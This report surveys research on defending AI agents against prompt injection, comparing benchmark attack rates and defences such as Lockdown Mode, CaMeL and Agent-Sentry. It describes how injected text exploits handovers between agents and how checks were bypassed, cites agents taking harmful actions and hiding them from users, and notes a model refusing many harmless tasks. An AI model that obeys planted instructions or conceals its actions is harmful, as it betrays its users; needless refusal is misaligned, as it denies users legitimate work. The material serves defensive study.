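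The test also reveals little about auto mode. With no check at all, attacks on the three Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts, so the check had almost nothing left to stop. Codex's review had more attacks to stop, and it cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated the review.

Other tests suggest that the models' resistance depends heavily on the attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adapts attacks from the company's own security research to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It includes newer models, and its results are much less comforting:

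| Model | Trajectory Labs, no check | Trajectory Labs, with check | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% (average of three Claude models) | 0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% | 33.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | Not tested | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not tested | Not tested | 10.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Not tested | Not tested | 2.4% |

PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and set out to build a benchmark on which the attacks succeed. It also ran the models at medium effort, while Trajectory Labs used higher settings. Still, a model that looked almost immune in one test failed a tenth of the time in another, and a team choosing a model cannot know which test the attacks on its own product will resemble.

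A newer model does not always resist attacks better, either. Claude Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5 on the office tasks, and 50.0% of the attacks succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 31.4% against Kimi K3. A company that relies on its model's resistance should repeat its security tests whenever it changes models, even if the agent's tools and data stay the same.

However, models from the same developer have often improved. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. It adds that Opus 5 had a perfect record in 129 browser scenarios only with auto mode on.

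### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker can usually try more than once. If a check misses each attempt with probability *m*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ. With the 7% miss rate from Apollo's tests, the chance of at least one miss in ten attempts is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

| Miss rate per attempt | At least one miss in 10 | At least one miss in 100 |
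|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 7% | 52% | 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, so these figures overstate the risk from an attacker who keeps sending the same attack. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 30 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, but VentureBeat reports that the success rate was only 78.6% even after 200 attempts. In some scenarios, the attack evidently kept failing however often the attacker tried. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

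Attackers do better when they can learn from failed attempts. In the public competition against 13 models, participants could keep revising their attacks, and Gray Swan counted 8,648 successes. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so a person reading the agent's replies might not have noticed.

Attackers can also try many targets at once. If someone sends a hostile email to 100,000 people whose assistants each have a 0.09% chance of following it, about 90 assistants would leak data on average. Ordinary phishing also has a low success rate, and an agent's user may not have to open the message. Someone who runs one agent on their own computer might reasonably accept this risk, but a company that provides the agent to millions of people will have some victims among its users.

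### Limits that do not depend on a model's judgement

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but notes that it allowed 11% of dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection, and doubts that any automated check could recognise a malicious software package when a project's own instructions call for it. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Later in August, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reported that a researcher had defeated the automated check. He agreed with the researcher that an agent that might attract an attacker should run in a sandbox, with restricted network access and no valuable credentials.

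Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that better training can never make a model completely resistant to hostile instructions. As long as a model identifies commands only by their wording, an attacker can imitate whatever wording it has learned to trust. They conclude that some hostile text will always have a non-zero chance of working, both on the model and on any learned filter that reads the same text.

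They offer only a sketch of a proof, and "non-zero" could mean one in a billion. A company might accept a risk that small, as it accepts the risk that someone will guess a long password, but nobody can currently show that the chance is so low for attacks that haven't been invented yet. Part of the argument also doesn't apply to auto mode, because its classifier never reads the hostile text. However, the classifier reads tool calls written by an agent that has read that text, and its decision is still a learned judgement.

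Bhattarai and Vu propose treating the model as untrusted. The model may suggest actions from a fixed list, and ordinary software allows or denies each one according to written rules. Every piece of data carries a label, and the software blocks confidential data from outgoing emails unless someone has formally released it. As in the separate-session design for the support assistant, the part of the system that reads strangers' text can't use powerful tools. A hostile email can't change how the software applies its rules, which is also the idea behind OpenAI's Lockdown Mode.

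Bhattarai and Vu argue that training can't make models trustworthy enough, because even a model with perfect intentions can't verify who wrote a sentence. They concede to critics that good rules are hard to write and that the rules will sometimes block legitimate work. They suggest targets of fewer than 5% wrongful blocks and less than a 10% loss in completed tasks, but don't report meeting them.

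*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed limits on six coding agents, all running the same open model, GLM-5.2. It gave them ordinary tasks with hostile material planted in them and measured the share of the attacker's intended effects that occurred. Blocking network access reduced that share from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the agents also completed 24.5 percentage points less of the legitimate work. On other tasks, a list of permitted commands reduced the attacker's effects by 48.1 points and legitimate work by only 1.5 points.

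They also tested review by a second model. When every request was approved automatically, 95.6% of the attacker's effects occurred, compared with 29.2% when the second model reviewed requests. Each defence was tested on different tasks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. A model that resisted attacks better would have left less for any of them to stop. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents could sometimes reach a forbidden result through a permitted command, the same kind of gap that Atlassian's web search setting left in Rovo.

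The two approaches overlap more than the dispute suggests. Anthropic's classifier has "hard deny" rules that forbid sending code or secrets outside, but a model still has to recognise that an action breaks one. One of Bhattarai and Vu's example rules lets an agent that has just read untrusted text open confidential files if the user confirms it. If the user has to confirm fifty times a day, the guarantee will depend on the same tired person who approves 97% of prompts.

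To decide how much to rely on checks and resistant models, a team can assume that one attack gets through and consider the worst it could do. If the support assistant could at worst give a customer bad advice, a check that stops most attacks may be good enough. If it could send out any customer's record, the team needs a limit that holds even when the model and the check both fail.

Fixed limits can also make human approval more useful. If software lets the assistant open only the exact links in a ticket, staff don't need to approve those links. They might see a request only when a customer's problem requires another site, perhaps twice a week, and the request would show the full address and the reason. This is closer to reviewing a plan, which people do sometimes reject, than to clicking through commands.

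## What does a narrower scope cost in usefulness?

Fixed limits keep working when the model and the automated check both fail, but they stop an agent from doing some of what its users want. When Zhu and colleagues cut their coding agents off from the network, the share of legitimate work the agents completed fell by 24.5 percentage points. How much a limit reduces usefulness depends mostly on whether people's tasks need the ability it removes.

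### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off ChatGPT features through which data could leak. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it was at first only for organisations such as large companies and schools, and it began to reach personal accounts in June. A help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists the changes:

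| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT sees only saved copies of pages, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web and may not display any in ordinary answers |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window | Users can't let it connect to the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse |
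| Apps on personal accounts | No live access to outside services, and no write actions, where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in managed workspaces | Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow |

A journalist using this mode could still upload leaked documents and ask for a summary. But ChatGPT couldn't check the documents against this morning's news or download a company's accounts to compare with them.

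Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, file uploads, image generation or conversation sharing. It also doesn't limit network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so turning it on in ChatGPT doesn't make a developer any safer in Codex.

OpenAI explains that administrators can keep some apps because critical workflows rely on them. It advises administrators not to enable any app they don't trust, or to let a trusted app write anything an attacker might be able to see. Adding an event to a private calendar might therefore be acceptable, but editing a page that customers can read would not be.

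Lockdown Mode removes only one part of the lethal trifecta, the outbound channel. Hostile text in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI warns that data could still leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities or new techniques. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point researchers had found a way past Lockdown Mode and that OpenAI had then fixed the flaw.

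### What an optional mode implies about the default

Willison (2026) liked the design because its rules don't depend on a model's judgement. But he pointed out that offering the mode implies ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI comes close to agreeing, since it acknowledges that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of some network features and labels a few of those features "Elevated Risk".

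OpenAI says most users don't need the extra protection. In February, it said the mode was meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the loss of features was worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle. ChatGPT has other defences by default, including checks on web addresses that might carry data out.

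This is reasonable for attacks that someone has to tailor to one victim, since few people are worth the effort. It is less convincing for hostile emails sent to many people. Many ordinary users also have tax records or medical letters in their accounts, and someone who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to look for a setting that prevents its worst effects.

On personal accounts, users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This makes it much less limiting, because someone can keep it on for chats about their finances and turn it off to plan a holiday. But people will be most tempted to turn it off when they run into a missing feature, and by then the chat may already contain the documents they wanted to protect.

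### What Meta's three designs give up

Lockdown Mode always restricts the same part of the trifecta. Meta sketched three hypothetical agents that satisfy its Rule of Two in different ways, each restricting the property that its job needs least. The lost tasks in this table follow from Meta's restrictions, though Meta doesn't list them itself:

| Agent | Property it gives up | Tasks it can't do unaided |
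|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | [C] Changing things and communicating freely | Book a room, pay a deposit, or open a web address it has composed from the user's travel dates |
| Web researcher | [B] Private data and sensitive systems | Read sites through the user's accounts, or compare what it finds with the user's files |
| Internal coder | [A] Untrusted input | Investigate a stranger's bug report, or look up a fix on a public forum |

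The travel assistant probably loses the least. Most people want to see the price and dates before they pay, and they book too rarely to get tired of approving. But the assistant couldn't book a cheap fare that appeared for ten minutes at night.

The web researcher can fill in forms and visit any site because it works in a sandbox where the user isn't logged in to anything. It suits questions about public matters, such as which heat pumps are quietest. If the question is private, the user has to put the details in the prompt, and a hostile page could obtain them. Meta addresses this risk by limiting what the agent knows beyond the prompt and telling users how their data might be shared.

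The internal coder works on a company's own systems with little supervision, so Meta filters what it reads by author. People review material the filter wrongly blocked, which could take a lot of time because most companies' software includes open-source code by outsiders. A looser filter would save time but let through more text from outsiders.

Meta reports no tests of these designs, but they show why the restriction that least reduces usefulness varies by product. The web research agent would lose little without access to private data, while the travel assistant couldn't make a booking without it.

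### Separate agents in a medical application

Some products need all three properties for a single job. Their developers can divide the job between isolated sessions, as the support assistant could when opening customers' links. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested a similar design in an application that writes medical reports, using invented patients.

In the original application, one agent had every tool and all the data, and it kept one conversation going across different users' requests. Kearns replaced it with four agents. One decides which agents a report needs, without seeing any patient data. Another finds the patient's records, a third compares X-rays, and the last writes the report. Each agent is called once per report and keeps no conversation afterwards. A policy file lists the tools each agent may use, and software blocks the rest.

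Kearns also moved the assembly of prompts from the user's browser to the server, and added software that screens requests for hostile text. Five small, cheap models generated 800 reports and faced 500 attacks, with these results:

| Measure | One agent with every tool | Four restricted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks through retrieved X-ray records | 31% | 10% |
| Successful attacks through free-text clinical fields | 42% | 25% |
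| Successful attacks through altered browser requests | 59% | Not tested, because the design removes this route |
| Accurate reports | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Runs that ended in an error | 24 of 400 | 7 of 400 |

So the restricted agents were more useful as well as safer. Kearns thinks smaller, more constrained tasks may have helped with both. But the median delay grew by about 7 to 22 seconds for ordinary reports and 5 to 72 seconds for Covid-19 reports, which need more tools. Costs rose by at most 20% for four of the five models, and by 51% for the smallest model on Covid-19 reports.

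The redesign worked best against attacks that needed something outside the task. In the attacks through X-ray records and clinical fields, disclosures of patient records fell from seven to none. Six times, the policy file blocked a tool call that an attacker wanted a model to make. But of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the Covid-19 diagnosis or its probability. The agent that writes the report has to be able to state a diagnosis, so removing tools can't prevent it from stating a false one. Kearns suggests having ordinary software copy the results of diagnostic tools into the report after the model finishes writing, but hasn't tested this.

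The experiment compared a complete redesign with an unusually insecure application, so it can't show how much separating the agents contributed. Kearns ran each attack only once per model, was the only judge of the results and didn't try attacks adapted to the new defences. The accuracy figures also cover only two fixed kinds of report. The new agents don't remember earlier requests, so they would be less useful to a doctor who wanted to discuss a case over several messages, and the figures don't measure that loss.

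Even so, it is good evidence that removing access an agent doesn't need can make it only slightly less useful. The agent that compares X-rays didn't need a patient's address, so it worked just as well without one.

### CaMeL and the cost of planning ahead

The steps for a medical report are the same every time, but a general assistant has to work out new steps for each request. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent do this without letting strangers' text determine the steps.

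Suppose a user asks an agent to send Friday's meeting notes to the colleague whose address is in them. CaMeL handles the request in stages:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and sends the email.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs to understand the notes, it passes them to a second model that has no tools.
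3. The software labels each piece of data with its sources and the people allowed to read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against written policies and allows or denies the call.

Hostile text in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the notes. But it could make the second model return an attacker's address instead of the colleague's. The labels are meant to catch this, since a policy can use them to forbid sending the notes to anyone who isn't allowed to read them.

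Writing those policies takes work. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of one of its tests because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each set of tools.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues measured CaMeL with several newer models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026). They adapted AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, so that a coordinating agent passed work to specialised ones. They used no data policies, so their results measure only the effect of planning before reading.

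| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5 scored low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps having recognised a security test. Excluding those tasks, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

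The few remaining attacks exploited the handover between agents. The coordinating agent put text from a web page or database into its instructions to another agent, whose planning model then treated that text as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this with multi-CaMeL, which passes such text separately so that the next planning model never receives it. No attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but with it GPT-5.5 completed only 66.0% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 24.7%.

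The weaker models lost roughly half their usefulness. GPT-5.5 lost 13 points with no measured gain in security, because no attack had succeeded against it even without multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded. They describe the loss of usefulness from multi-CaMeL as modest for the strongest models, but Fable 5's success rate fell from 88.4% to 67.9% on a second set of tasks, about maintaining industrial equipment.

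Most of the failures happened because the program was already written when the agent found something unexpected. An ordinary agent can then add a step, but CaMeL can only follow branches that the planning model wrote in advance. Sometimes this led to a wrong answer rather than an obvious failure. When one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, it returned data for nearby dates, and the coordinating agent's program continued as normal.

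### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. This may explain why *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) could describe CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an unprotected agent's. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

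With the CaMeL defence, agents completed none of the tasks on any of the four models tested. No attacks succeeded either, but attacks are easy to prevent when an agent completes no tasks. With no defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of the attacks succeeded.

Another defence, Tool Filter, narrows an agent's scope at the start of each task by keeping only the tools that the request seems to need. With GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate to 4.2%, but the agent completed only 8.3% of the tasks because the filter often removed tools the agent needed later. A third defence, DRIFT, starts with a plan but can revise it as the agent works. With DRIFT, the agent completed 30.0% of the tasks, and 0.8% of the attacks succeeded.

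These were older models, and a stronger planning model might anticipate more. But it couldn't plan for an instruction nobody could have predicted. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, the sender has to be able to influence what the agent does. CaMeL is much better suited to tasks like paying a known bill or sending a weekly report.

### Limits learned from normal use

In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both fixed plans and handwritten policies. Their software learns what legitimate work looks like by recording an agent's normal runs, including where the inputs to each tool call came from. For example, an email agent might often read a message and forward it, but almost never forward a message and then delete it. When the agent proposes an action, a classifier compares it with the recorded patterns. If the result is unclear, the software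 checks whether it has seen the same recipient or account before, from a trusted source. A language model judges the remaining actions, about 3% of the total in the main test.

The researchers tested the software on recordings of normal runs and successful attacks, so without it, all of them would have gone through. The table gives the better of the software's two versions in each test.

| Test | Normal runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
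|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own tasks, on runs it hadn't learned from | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, on the same runs it had learned from | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, on runs it hadn't learned from | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, after learning only from the researchers' own tasks | 79.1% | 95.0% |

Sequeira and colleagues give the second row as their main result, but the last two rows better indicate how the software would handle unfamiliar work. In the last row, the software blocked about a fifth of legitimate runs. Learned limits therefore mainly hinder people who want to do something new. A company would probably see many wrongful blocks just after adding a feature, when the software has few normal runs to learn from.

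On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of legitimate tasks. It also took about 27 seconds per run, compared with four to five for Agent-Sentry. But the comparison favors Agent-Sentry, because CaMeL had to carry out the tasks while Agent-Sentry only had to approve recordings of tasks an agent had already completed.

Agent-Sentry also gives no guarantee. It relies partly on the agent's model to report where each input came from, although it checks some of those reports. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a fake invoice that looks just like a real one, because the agent normally pays invoices.

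### Do strict limits drive users to other tools?

If an approved assistant can't do something employees need, they may paste company documents into a personal account on another service, where the company can't control what happens to those documents. The narrower scope would then make the company less safe, even if the approved assistant never leaked anything.

Kearns's medical application shows how something like this can happen among developers. Mendix, the platform they used, didn't let them connect a database directly to an agent. Kearns considers this separation good security practice, but the developers still had to get the data to the model. They copied patient records into temporary objects, which the database's access rules didn't cover and users' browsers could read and change. The attacks that succeeded 59% of the time used this workaround.

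Users also seem to avoid controls that slow them down, as when developers bypass Claude Code's permission checks. But those developers stayed with the same product, and some may have been working in a sandbox where bypassing the checks was safe. Neither example measures how often employees leave a restricted assistant for a less governed one. A company could investigate this by comparing the use of unapproved AI services before and after it introduces a limit, and by asking people which missing feature led them to use another service.

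Some limits are much more likely than others to drive users away. Nobody will leave an assistant because its X-ray agent can't see patients' addresses, but people might well leave one that can't read today's news. A company that turns on Lockdown Mode for everyone can expect some employees to look for another way to search the web.

A company could offer a second approved agent for that work, similar to Meta's web researcher, with live browsing but no access to company data. Employees would have less reason to use a personal account. They would have to copy information between the two agents, and some would paste in a confidential paragraph to save time. But they would choose what to paste, and a hostile web page could expose only that paragraph rather than everything the employee can open.
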